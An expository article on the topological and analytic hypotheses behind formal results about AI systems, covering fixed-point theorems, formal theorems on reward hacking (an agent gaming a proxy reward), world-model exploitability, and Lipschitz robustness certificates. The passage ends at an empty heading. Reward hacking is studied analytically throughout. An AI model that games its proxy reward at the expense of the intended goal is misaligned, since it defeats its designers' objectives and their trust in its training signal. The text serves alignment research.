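# Continuity and Compactness Assumptions in Formal Arguments about AI Behavior

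## What continuity, compactness and convexity do in a proof

Some arguments about how an AI system will behave are theorems. For example, researchers have proved that no sufficiently small change to a picture alters the label that particular image classifiers give it, and that an agent with a given goal has a best way of acting. These theorems derive their conclusions from hypotheses, which are conditions assumed without proof. If a hypothesis does not hold, the proof no longer supports the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

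Many of these hypotheses concern the shape of a space or the smoothness of a map. For example, a proof may assume that the set of inputs is compact or that the map from one state to the next is continuous. Such properties come from topology and analysis, the parts of mathematics that deal with nearness and limits. They suit the real number line better than software, because a language model chooses each token (a word or a piece of one) from a finite list and a processor stores numbers to a limited number of digits. Some theorems still hold unchanged for a finite machine, but others fail.

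### The properties

A map assigns an output to every input. It is continuous if small enough changes in the input keep the change in the output as small as we like. Formally, f is continuous at p if for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that f(x) is within ε of f(p) whenever x is within δ of p. For example, doubling a number is continuous (take δ = ε/2). Grading scores as pass or fail with a pass mark of 50 is discontinuous at 50, because a score of 50 passes but any lower score fails, however close it is to 50.

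Continuity puts no figure on how fast the output may move. A Lipschitz constant does. It is a number L such that outputs never differ by more than L times the distance between inputs:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|

The map that triples a number has Lipschitz constant L = 3. Every map with a Lipschitz constant is continuous, but some continuous maps have no Lipschitz constant. The square root, for example, is continuous between 0 and 1, but from 0 to 0.0001 it rises by 0.01, a hundred times the distance. This ratio grows without bound as the interval shrinks toward 0.

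A space is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. The interval [0, 1] is compact. The same interval without its endpoints is not, because 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … converges to 0, which is outside it. The half-line [0, ∞) isn't compact either, because 1, 2, 3, … has no convergent subsequence. In ordinary finite-dimensional space, a set is compact exactly when it is closed (it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points) and bounded. In infinite-dimensional spaces, a closed and bounded set may not be compact. For example, the infinite lists (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …), (0, 0, 1, …) and so on all have length 1, but any two of them are √2 apart, so no subsequence converges.

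Compactness can equivalently be defined using open sets, which contain a small ball around each of their points. A space is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of those sets already do. The lecture notes *Compactness, EVT, Correspondences* (2023) show how the interval (0, 1) fails this test. The intervals (1/n, 1) together cover it, but any finite number of them leaves out points near 0. The notes present compactness as a kind of finiteness, and every finite set is compact. A computer with a fixed memory has finitely many states, so compactness is rarely the assumption that fails for such a machine.

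A set is convex if it contains every mixture αx + (1 − α)y of its members x and y, with α between 0 and 1. A disk is convex, but a ring is not, because the midpoint of two opposite points lies in the hole. The two-point set {0, 1} is not convex either, because it lacks 1/2. Randomizing often solves this problem for sets like {0, 1}. If an agent may choose 1 with any probability, the available probabilities form the whole interval [0, 1], which is convex.

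A space is connected if it cannot be split into two separate open parts. An interval is connected and {0, 1} is not. Every convex set is connected, but the ring is connected without being convex.

Some maps return a set of answers instead of one, usually because of a tie. For example, an agent with two options tied for first has two best choices. A set-valued map is upper hemicontinuous if its set of answers can suddenly shrink, but not grow, when the input moves slightly away from a point. Formally, if an open set V contains all the answers at p, then V also contains all the answers at every x close enough to p. Wilkins (2024), in *Correspondences and Hemicontinuity*, compares two maps that differ only at 0. Both return the interval [1, 2] for negative inputs and [0, 3] for positive ones. If the answer at 0 is [0, 3], the map is upper hemicontinuous, because moving left only removes answers.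 If the answer at 0 is [1, 2], the property fails, because moving right by any amount adds the answer 3, which is a distance of 1 from the nearest answer at 0.

Optimization tends to produce the well-behaved kind of map. If an agent chooses a probability p to maximize t · p, its best choice is 0 when t is negative and 1 when t is positive, and every p is equally good when t = 0. The set of best choices shrinks to a single point as t moves away from 0. Berge's maximum theorem, which *Compactness, EVT, Correspondences* also covers, extends this to any continuous payoff, provided the set of options is compact and varies continuously.

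### What the theorems deliver

A fixed point of a map is an input that the map sends to itself. Four of the six theorems below are about fixed points, and their proofs use quite different methods.

| Theorem | Hypotheses | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme value | Continuous real-valued map on a nonempty compact space | The map has a largest and a smallest value |
| Intermediate value | Continuous real-valued map on a connected space | The map takes every value between any two of its values |
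| Brouwer | Continuous map from a nonempty, compact, convex set in finite-dimensional space to itself | At least one fixed point |
| Kakutani | Upper hemicontinuous set-valued map from such a set to itself, with nonempty, closed, convex sets of answers | At least one point that is among its own answers |
| Banach | Map from a nonempty complete space (one with no missing limits) to itself, with a Lipschitz constant below 1 | Exactly one fixed point, and iteration from any start converges to it |
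| Tarski | Order-preserving map from a complete lattice to itself | At least one fixed point |

### A best option and a crossed threshold

The proof of the extreme value theorem uses compactness and continuity once each. Let s be the least upper bound of the values of the map f, and choose a sequence of points whose values converge to s. Because the space is compact, some subsequence converges to a point x in the space. Because f is continuous, f(x) = s, so f attains its maximum at x.

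Now suppose an agent names any positive whole number n and receives 1 − 1/n. Every larger number gives a higher payoff, so no choice is best. The payoff is continuous, but the set of positive whole numbers is unbounded and therefore not compact. Near-best options still exist, since n = 1000 falls short of 1 by only a thousandth. Without continuity, even near-best options can disappear. *Compactness, EVT, Correspondences* gives the example f(x) = 1/x with f(0) = 0, on the compact interval [−1, 1]. The values grow without bound as x approaches 0 from the right, so no option is close to best. Near-best options exist on any space if the payoffs are bounded above, as they are in the first example but not the second.

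Arguments that something must cross a threshold use the intermediate value theorem. If a classifier's probability of "yes" moves continuously from 0.1 to 0.9 as one picture morphs into another, some picture along the way gets exactly 0.5. Without continuity, the probability can jump past 0.5, just as a result jumps from fail to pass at the pass mark. The domain must also be connected, since otherwise there may be no intermediate inputs. For example, the map on {0, 1} that sends 0 to −1 and 1 to 1 is continuous but never takes the value 0.

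The theorem does not require full continuity, however. *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications* (Tarski, 1955) proves a version for functions on an interval that jump only upward, if at all. If such a function starts at or above a level c and ends at or below it, it takes the value c somewhere, because it can skip c only while rising.

### Fixed points from the shape of the space

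In one dimension, Brouwer's theorem follows from the intermediate value theorem. Let f map [0, 1] continuously to itself, and let g(x) = f(x) − x. Then g is continuous, with g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0, so g(x) = 0 for some x, which means f(x) = x. The proof in higher dimensions needs more advanced tools, which L. E. J. Brouwer and others developed around 1910.

Small examples show what each hypothesis contributes:

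- The map x + 1 shifts every point of the real line and fixes none. The line is convex and closed but unbounded.
- The map (x + 1)/2 takes each point of the interval (0, 1) halfway to 1. Its fixed point would be 1, which the interval lacks, since it is not closed.
- A quarter turn of a ring moves every point. The same turn of a full disk fixes the center, which in the ring is part of the hole.
- Negation on {0, 1} swaps the two points. Extended to the interval as 1 − x, it fixes 1/2.
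- The map on [0, 1] that gives 1 below 1/2 and 0 from 1/2 upward has no fixed point, because it jumps across the place where one would be.

Convexity is also stronger than necessary. One can bend a disk into a crescent without tearing it, and every continuous map from the crescent to itself still has a fixed point. Because the ring has a hole, some continuous maps from it to itself have no fixed point, but others do, such as the one that leaves every point where it is.

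Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point but doesn't identify it, limit how many there are or provide a way to reach one. For example, the only fixed point of the map 1 − x is 1/2, but applying the map repeatedly from 0.2 gives values that alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever.

Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 theorem guarantees a fixed point for maps with certain jumps, once those jumps are filled in. Suppose the jumping map from the list returns the whole interval [0, 1] at 1/2. Every hypothesis then holds, and 1/2 is a fixed point because it belongs to the set returned there. If the map returns only the endpoints {0, 1} at 1/2, it is still upper hemicontinuous, but that set is not convex and there is no fixed point. If it returns only 0 at 1/2, convexity holds but upper hemicontinuity fails, and again there is no fixed point. In applications, the filled-in interval usually represents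 how an agent can randomize between two options when it is indifferent between them. *Compactness, EVT, Correspondences* uses the theorem this way to show that games have a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Researchers have also used fixed-point theorems for agents that reason about themselves.

### Fixed points from shrinking distances or from order

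Banach's theorem, from 1922, does not require compactness or convexity. Its central hypothesis is that the map has a Lipschitz constant L below 1, so each application shrinks the distance between any two points to at most L times what it was. If we iterate the map from any starting point, each step is at most L times as long as the one before, so after n steps the remaining steps have a total length of at most Lⁿ/(1 − L) times that of the first step. The points therefore get arbitrarily close to one another. In a complete space every such sequence has a limit, and here the limit is a fixed point. There cannot be a second fixed point, because the map would have to bring the two closer together while leaving both in place. For the map x/2 + 1, starting from 0, the sequence runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, … and is within 0.002 of the fixed point 2 after ten steps.

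The contraction factor must stay below some fixed number less than 1 for every pair of points. On the half-line from 1 upward, the map x + 1/x brings every pair of points strictly closer, but the factor approaches 1 as the points grow. The map has no fixed point, since 1/x is never 0, and iteration from 1 gives 2, 2.5, 2.9 and so on, growing without bound. On a compact space, bringing every pair strictly closer is enough to guarantee a fixed point. The space must also be complete. The map x/2 on the positive numbers up to 1 halves all distances, but its iterates converge to 0, which is not in the set.

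Tarski's theorem uses order instead of distance. A lattice is a partially ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, and the lattice is complete if every subset has both. The interval [0, 1] is a complete lattice, and so is the collection of all subsets of a set, ordered by inclusion. A map f preserves order if x ≤ y always implies f(x) ≤ f(y).

In Tarski's proof, let u be the least upper bound of all elements x with x ≤ f(x). For each such x, x ≤ u, hence x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u). So f(u) is also an upper bound, and u ≤ f(u). Applying f to both sides gives f(u) ≤ f(f(u)), so f(u) is one of the elements that u bounds, and f(u) ≤ u. Therefore f(u) = u. Any other fixed point also lies below u, so u is the largest fixed point.

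That argument doesn't use limits, so the map need not be continuous. For example, the map on [0, 1] that gives 0.3 below 1/2 and 0.8 from 1/2 upward has fixed points at 0.3 and 0.8. The argument also works in discrete cases. For instance, a rule might take any set of statements from a finite list and add whatever follows from them in one step. This rule preserves inclusion, so some set already contains everything the rule would add. The theorem doesn't apply to negation on {0, 1} because negation reverses the order.

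The whole numbers are not a complete lattice, and the map n + 1 on them preserves order but has no fixed point. Davis (1955), in *A Characterization of Complete Lattices*, answered a question of Tarski's by proving that every incomplete lattice has such a map. So although the crescent shows that Brouwer's conclusion can hold without convexity, the completeness hypothesis can be weakened only by restricting the maps.

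### Discrete spaces and the choice of distance

In a discrete space, each point p has some distance δ within which there is no other point. The whole numbers are discrete, and so are token sequences if distance means the number of edits between them. Every map from a discrete space is continuous, because the only input within δ of p is p itself, where the output does not change. For example, a rule that labels texts "safe" if they have an even number of tokens and "dangerous" otherwise is continuous under edit distance. Assuming continuity on such a space therefore adds nothing to a proof, and any strong conclusion must depend on something else.

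A discrete space with more than one point is also disconnected, because any single point and the set of all other points are both open. A continuous function on such a space can therefore take values below and above a threshold without ever equalling it. A discrete space is compact only if it is finite. Lipschitz constants still restrict how much a function can vary. The map that sends even numbers to 0 and odd numbers to 1000 is continuous on the whole numbers, but it has no Lipschitz constant below 1000. A numerical bound is therefore far more informative than continuity alone when the inputs are discrete.

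Continuity and compactness depend on how we measure distance, and that choice is itself an assumption. If any two different points of [0, 1] are exactly 1 apart, then every map on the interval is continuous, including the one that jumps at 1/2. But the interval is no longer compact or connected, so Brouwer's theorem still does not apply.

The choice of distance can determine whether Banach's theorem applies. The map on the plane that sends (x, y) to (2y, x/8) takes (0, 1) to (2, 0), which is twice as far from the origin in ordinary distance, so the theorem does not apply. If the distance between two points is instead the difference in x plus four times the difference in y, the same map halves every distance. The theorem then applies, with the origin as the unique fixed point. An analyst can use whichever distance makes this proof work, because the fixed point is the same either way. In a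 guarantee about "all inputs within distance r", however, the distance is part of the conclusion, so a different choice covers different inputs.

### The theorem, the model and the running system

An audit of a formal argument compares the theorem, the model it describes, and the running system. An auditor can work out on paper whether the model satisfies the theorem's hypotheses. But no proof inside the model can establish that the system behaves like the model, because that depends on the system's code, hardware and surroundings.

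Suppose a controller repeatedly replaces its setting x with 0.9 − x. In the model, x is any real number from 0 to 0.9, Brouwer's hypotheses all hold, and the fixed point is 0.45. If the actual device stores settings to one decimal place, it cannot store 0.45, and when it starts at 0.4 it alternates between 0.5 and 0.4 forever. With a second decimal place the device could store 0.45, but it would still never reach that setting from 0.4.

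## How to find the assumption a theorem depends on

A theorem may list a dozen hypotheses, and usually only a few of them carry the conclusion. Some are there for convenience, and now and then a proof relies on one that the statement leaves out. An auditor can sort them in six steps:

1. List every space in the argument (inputs, states, policies, goals) and how the argument measures distance in it.
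2. Mark each claim that something exists, such as a best option, a fixed point or a crossing. Phrases like "the optimal policy" often hide such a claim.
3. Name the theorem that supplies the object, and write out its hypotheses.
4. Delete the hypotheses one at a time and look for a counterexample, starting with the smallest cases: two points, one state, a straight line.
5. Compare each space with the real system.
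6. Class the result. It is intact if the conclusion holds for the system anyway, repairable if it holds once we add a condition that the system meets, weakened if only a narrower or approximate conclusion holds, and empty if nothing about the system follows.

The controller that stores one decimal place is a weakened case because it changes every setting, but changes 0.4 and 0.5 by only 0.1. An argument that some text between two others must get a probability of exactly 0.5 is empty, because a single edit can move the probability from 0.1 to 0.9.

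### Two theorems about reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when an agent does well on the reward its designers wrote down (the proxy) and badly on what they wanted (the true reward). In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition and proved one theorem for continuous sets of policies and another for finite sets.

Their setting has finitely many states and at least two actions. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Taking action a in state s earns a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ multiplies rewards at step t by γᵗ. The visit counts F(s, a) of a policy are the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. Its value J, the expected total reward, is the sum over all states and actions

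J = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

The value is therefore linear in the visit counts. Visit counts halfway between those of two policies have a value halfway between theirs.

Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) but J₂(π) > J₂(π′). If J₁ is the true value and J₂ the proxy, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy and lowers the true value. A reward function is trivial if all policies in the set have the same value under it, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all the policies identically. Hacking is impossible in both of these cases, so the theorems are about the rest:

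- Theorem 1: if the set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial reward functions that are not equivalent are hackable.
- Theorem 2: for any finite set of policies, at least two of which differ in visit counts, and any reward function, there is a non-trivial second reward function that is neither equivalent to the first nor hackable with it.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward gives 1 for each room, [1, 1, 1], and the proxy leaves out the kitchen, [1, 1, 0]. If the robot can only clean a room completely or not at all, the two rewards are unhackable. A lower proxy reward means the robot cleans at least one fewer of the attic and bedroom, and cleaning the kitchen adds back at most 1, so the true reward cannot rise.

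The house and the rewards stay the same, but the set of policies changes so that the robot can now clean each room with some probability. Under the policy (0.5, 0, 0), it cleans the attic half the time and earns 0.5 under both rewards. Under (0.4, 0, 0.5), the true reward is 0.9 and the proxy reward is 0.4. Moving from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy reward but cuts the true reward by nearly half.

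### Where openness and linearity enter

Theorem 1 involves a space of policies, with distance measured between action probabilities, and a space of visit counts. With |S| states and |A| actions, both spaces have |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. The theorem claims that there are two policies that are ranked in opposite orders. The proof uses no maximum or fixed point, so it doesn't depend on compactness, even though the set of all policies is compact.

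The proof uses Brouwer's theorem on invariance of domain, which says that a continuous one-to-one map from an open set in n-dimensional space into n-dimensional space has an open image. Visit counts vary continuously with the policy. Where every action has positive probability, the visit counts also determine the policy, because the probability of action a in state s is the visit count F(s, a) divided by the total visits to s. An open set of such policies therefore gives an open set of visit counts, and from any point in that set we can take a small step in every direction without leaving it.

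Linearity does the rest. Skalse and colleagues compare the planes on which each value is constant, but a shorter calculation reaches the same result. Keep only the part of each reward function that can affect comparisons between policies, scale both parts to length 1, and call them r₁ and r₂. Let c = r₁ · r₂. Unless the two are identical, c < 1, and a step in the direction d = r₁ − r₂ gives

r₁ · d = 1 − c > 0 and r₂ · d = c − 1 < 0

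One value rises and the other falls, so the rewards are hackable. If r₁ = r₂, the rewards rank all policies alike.

If we delete the openness assumption, the yes-or-no robot becomes a counterexample to the theorem. But hacking can occur without openness. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable even for the yes-or-no robot, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward.

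To test whether the theorem needs linearity, suppose an agent's only choice is its probability p of finishing a task. Let the true objective be p and the proxy be max(p, 1/2). Both are continuous, and they never rank two policies in opposite orders. But the proxy gives the same score to every p below 1/2, so the two objectives are not equivalent, and continuity cannot replace linearity in the theorem.

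Other hypotheses matter less. Skalse and colleagues assume that every state is reachable, but we can remove unreachable states because behavior in them cannot affect any value. They also allow γ = 1, which makes the sum of the visit counts, 1/(1 − γ), infinite, but requiring γ < 1 fixes this.

### The condition missing from Theorem 2

The proof of Theorem 2 moves continuously from the reward function R₁ to its negative, −R₁, which reverses every strict ranking. By the intermediate value theorem, each difference in value between two policies that changes sign must pass through zero. There are finitely many pairs of policies, so there is a first moment when a new tie appears. No ranking has reversed at that moment, so the reward function there is unhackable with R₁, but the new tie means it is not equivalent to R₁.

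This argument works only if the path from R₁ to −R₁ avoids trivial reward functions, which give every policy the same value. Skalse and colleagues count dimensions to show that such a path exists, but they count as though a trivial reward function had to give every policy a value of zero, which imposes one condition too many. When there are only two policies, a reward function is trivial whenever it gives both the same value. That single equation defines a flat surface with R₁ on one side and −R₁ on the other, so every path between them crosses it.

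A set of two policies is enough for a counterexample. Any non-trivial second reward ranks them either in the same order as the first reward, which makes it equivalent, or in the opposite order, which makes it hackable. Larger sets can also be counterexamples. If an agent with one state and two actions can choose the first action only with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, it has eleven policies. Every non-trivial reward ranks them in increasing or decreasing order of that probability, so the same argument applies.

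*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies the missing hypothesis, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If three policies have visit counts that are not on one line, a trivial reward must satisfy two independent conditions, so the set of trivial rewards has too few dimensions to divide the reward space. Adding this hypothesis repairs Theorem 2 without changing the rest of the proof, and most realistic sets of policies satisfy it.

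### Does finiteness rescue a real system?

A computer stores probabilities to a limited number of digits, so it can represent only finitely many policies, and a finite set of policies contains no open set. Read literally, Theorem 1 therefore never applies to a digital system and the corrected Theorem 2 nearly always does, though this gives little reassurance to someone designing a proxy.

Suppose the robot's cleaning probabilities must be multiples of 1/m, and the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and r for the kitchen, with r between 0 and 1. The robot can add k steps of kitchen cleaning and give up x steps elsewhere. The true reward rises if x < k, and the proxy falls if x > rk. Because x is a whole number, both can happen only if rk < k − 1, which is easiest to satisfy when k = m. So the proxy is unhackable exactly when r ≥ 1 − 1/m. With yes-or-no cleaning (m = 1), every r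 meets this condition. With half steps r must be at least 0.5, with one decimal place 0.9 and with two decimal places 0.99. As the steps get finer, the minimum r approaches 1, so in the limit the only unhackable proxy is the true reward.

More generally, a reversed pair of policies satisfies two strict inequalities. Values vary continuously with the policy, so the pair stays reversed if we round both policies finely enough.

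The number of policies matters too. Suppose all the visit counts lie in a plane but not on one line. Only the direction of a reward function within that plane affects the ranking, and the ranking changes only when this direction is perpendicular to the difference between two policies. Among n policies there are at most n(n − 1) directions of difference, so the perpendiculars cut the circle of reward directions into at most n(n − 1) arcs. If the true reward has no ties, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable only if it points into the same arc or exactly at one of its ends. When all the differences point in different directions, the arcs have these average widths:

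| Policies | Arcs | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 60° |
| 4 | 12 | 30° |
| 10 | 90 | 4° |
| 100 | 9,900 | 0.036° |

This calculation is not in either paper, but it agrees with an example from Skalse and colleagues with two states and two actions, where visit counts lie in a plane and there are four deterministic policies. They found by computer that reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 strict orderings of these policies, one for each arc. In more than two dimensions, the arcs become cones and the angles differ, but adding policies can still only divide the existing regions further.

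Limiting the agent to sensible policies doesn't help much either. Skalse and colleagues show that the set of policies within any positive margin of the best value contains an open set, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies. The resulting losses can be large. Suppose the robot's cleaning probabilities must be within 0.01 of 0 or 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and no other room could switch to cleaning only the attic, with a probability of 0.01 of cleaning it. The proxy would then rise from 0 to 0.01 while the true reward fell from 1 to 0.01.

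However, Theorem 1 shows only that a harmful switch exists, and training may never make it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it counts policies that do well on the true reward but badly on the proxy, and optimization is unlikely to find such policies. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which optimizing a hand-built proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

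Later work avoids the theorem by considering fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) rules out hacking between a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies the definition of hacking to the policies along a training path, where an imperfect checker accepts or rejects each answer. That path is a curve, so in two or more dimensions it contains no open set, and whether hacking occurs depends on the particular checker's errors. In the paper's model of training, acceptance rises along any stretch of the path where correctness falls.

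Theorem 1 therefore predicts nothing about a given training run. It is still a good reason not to trust a proxy just because it omits only a detail, since rounding doesn't remove the reversals unless it is very coarse.

### When the world model is wrong

An agent that plans ahead uses a world model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines two world models as exploitable if, with the reward fixed, they rank two policies in strictly opposite orders. The definition matches that of hackable rewards, but the proof of Theorem 1 does not apply to world models, because value is not linear in these probabilities. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it leaves a room for good, which happens with probability q at each step. With discount factor γ, its value is 1/(1 − γ(1 − q)). When γ = 0.9, this is 10 at q = 0 and 1 at q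 = 1, so a linear function would give 5.5 at q = 0.5, but the actual value is about 1.8.

The proof in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* instead uses the fact that value is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. If the values under two world models have different directions of steepest increase anywhere in an open set of policies, some small change in policy raises one value and lowers the other. If the directions agree throughout the open set, they agree for all policies because the values are ratios of polynomials, and the models are equivalent. So any two non-trivial, non-equivalent world models are exploitable on every set of policies that contains an open set, and Theorem 1 follows as a special case. The argument does not apply to the proxy max(p, 1/2) because it is not a ratio of polynomials.

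The guarantee in Theorem 2 has no counterpart for finite sets. The paper's counterexample has two states and three policies: one earns 1 at every step, one earns nothing, and one earns 1 only in the first state. The third policy ranks between the other two under every world model, so all world models are equivalent and no safe pair of non-equivalent models exists. The example involves no exploitation and shows only that the conditions that guarantee an interesting safe proxy for a reward do not guarantee one for a world model.

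Other finite sets of policies allow exploitation, even sets with only two. Suppose one action keeps the agent in a rewarding state and the other risks leaving it forever. A world model that swaps the effects of the two actions reverses the ranking of the policies. The paper leaves open which finite sets guarantee a safe pair.

A weakened result does survive. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the two models never differ by more than δ in the probability of any event at the next step. Then no two policies change order by more than ε under both models, provided that the effective planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

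H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is 11. At a horizon of 100, the same one-percent error allows reversals of almost 50, out of a maximum total reward of 100. The bound is tight, because some pairs of models reach it, but it can be far too high for others. In one of the paper's examples, the largest reversal is 0.66 and the bound is 8.79. Unlike the exact theorem, this result applies to every set of policies, finite or infinite.

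### What a proof assistant adds

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written as code. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a theorem's statement lists each hypothesis, and the checker rejects any step that does not follow. If someone had written the original proof of Theorem 2 in Lean, the checker would have rejected the dimension count.

In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026) found a similar gap in a textbook lemma about recovering a noise signal from a filter's output. The textbook proof changes the order of an infinite double sum, which Lean does not allow without a justification. They then found a signal that doubles with each step into the past and that the filter turns into zero, so no inverse filter could recover it. As repairs, they show that the lemma holds for every signal if the noise is bounded, and with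 probability one if the noise only has finite variance.

Gaps like this are common. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents a system that translates papers into Lean and tests it on three papers its developers had written. They had to revise five of the seven results in one paper and 15 of the 29 in another. In one case, a formula gave 3/2 instead of the correct value, 3/4, because the proof used an independence condition that the paper's assumptions did not imply. *Ripple* (2026), on computing with chemical reactions, reports published theorems that were correct even though their proofs had unstated hypotheses and faulty intermediate steps.

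A checked proof proves only the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that the statement means what readers think it means. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, gives the example of a library that defines "IsPrime" as "prime and greater than 3". Lean would correctly accept a proof that every number satisfying "IsPrime" leaves remainder 1 or 5 when divided by 6, but a reader who trusted the name would wrongly apply the result to 2 and 3.

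It is easy to assume a compactness condition that is too weak for the theorem. A set is totally bounded if, for every radius ε, finitely many balls of that radius cover it. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a Lean library for learning theory, an AI system tried to prove a bound for totally bounded sets, but the bound required a limit on how fast the number of balls grows when the radius halves. Total boundedness makes the number finite for each radius but doesn't limit its growth. The AI reviewed the false statement several times without catching the error before a human constructed a counterexample.

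A formalizer can also complete a proof by assuming what it was supposed to prove. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a generated theorem that assumed properties the original paper had derived from convexity, which can make the result strictly weaker. One remedy is the audit in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026), which checks whether each assumption comes from the source text or a technical need of Lean, and flags any that come from neither as drift.

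A listed hypothesis may still be false. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) presents Lean-checked results about AI coding systems that improve themselves. Where a result is statistical, the paper includes the statistical content as an explicit hypothesis and says so in its tables. This is honest, but only data from the coding systems can show whether those hypotheses hold.

The checking software can also have errors. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean's compiled code disagree with its logical definitions, which made it possible to "prove" any statement. The problem was visible in Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof, which included an extra axiom that the compiler can be trusted.

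For deployed software, the larger risk lies in what the proof assumes about the machine. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions for an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof. The proof assumes that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct, and that about 1,200 lines of startup code have left the kernel in a sound state. Its guarantee that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through timing. The developers consider these assumptions much more likely to cause trouble than the proof checker.

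kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. A Claude agent ran the program more than 105 million times on inputs designed to break it and found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find a crash in the archive-reading code, which nobody had verified, and a memory error in the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on.

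## Checking a Lipschitz robustness certificate

An image classifier can change its answer when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers look for such alterations by attacking the classifier, but a failed attack does not prove that none exist. A robustness certificate proves that the classifier gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given one. The kind that requires the least computation uses only a Lipschitz constant and one run of the network.

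### From layers to a radius

A classifier gives each class a score and returns the class with the highest score. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that no classifier with more than one label has a Lipschitz constant, because the label jumps wherever the lead passes from one class to another. The scores can have one, however, and the certificate works with them:

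1. Bound each layer. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a fixed vector and replaces negative results with 0, a step known as ReLU. The last two operations never move two points further apart. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the spectral norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector.
2. Multiply the layers' constants. If one layer stretches distances by at most 4 and the next by at most 0.5, the two together stretch them by at most 2. The product over all layers is L.
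3. Run the network on the input and subtract the second-highest score from the highest. The difference is the margin.
4. Divide to get the certified radius:

r = margin / (L · √2)

The factor of √2 appears because the top score and the runner-up can move at the same time. If the top score falls by a and the runner-up rises by a, the margin shrinks by 2a, but the list of scores moves a Euclidean distance of only √(a² + a²) = a√2. The margin can therefore shrink by up to √2 times the distance the scores move, and the scores move at most L times as far as the input.

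Suppose the top two scores are 2.0 and 0.8 and L = 2. The margin is 1.2, so the radius is 1.2/(2 × 1.414), or about 0.42. We can check this by working backward from a tie. If the two scores meet at 1.4, each has moved by 0.6, so the list of scores has moved by about 0.85. Since L = 2, the input must have moved by at least half that, or about 0.42.

The proof compares two inputs at a time and uses no maximum or fixed point, so it needs neither compactness nor convexity. It also works on a finite set of inputs, such as images with 256 brightness levels. The certificate does require L to be a valid Lipschitz bound for the computation that actually runs.

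If L is larger than the true Lipschitz constant, the certificate is still valid, but the certified radius is smaller than necessary. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, together they leave every input unchanged. The true constant is therefore 1, but multiplying the layers' constants gives 2 × 2 = 4, which makes the certified radius a quarter of what the true constant would give. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes this product as easy to compute but typically loose. A constant that only has to hold near one input can be much smaller, but the certifier must recompute it for each input, and the exact methods work only for small networks.

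Because of this waste, useful certificates usually come from networks designed to keep L small. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one photograph. The margin of an ordinary network, ResNet-56, is 10.2 but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24. A large margin is therefore not evidence of robustness unless L is known.

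### Stable but wrong, or stable in the wrong distance

A certificate shows that the network gives the same label to every input near the tested one, but that label may be wrong. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that on HIGGS, a particle-physics task, the standard check certified 82.9% of test cases, but only 62.7% of cases were both certified and correctly classified. About a fifth of the test cases were therefore certified but misclassified.

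The radius also applies only to the distance measure used in the proof. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. A Euclidean radius of 0.3 covers changing one pixel by 0.3, or every pixel by 0.3/28, about 0.011. Brightening every pixel by 0.05 moves the image a distance of 28 × 0.05 = 1.4, so the certificate does not cover this change, although a person would hardly notice it.

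Luo and colleagues give the formula for other distances. If distance means the largest change in any single number in the input, the radius is the margin divided by 2L, with L also measured using that distance. For text, certificates use the number of edits as the distance instead.

### Constants that are too small

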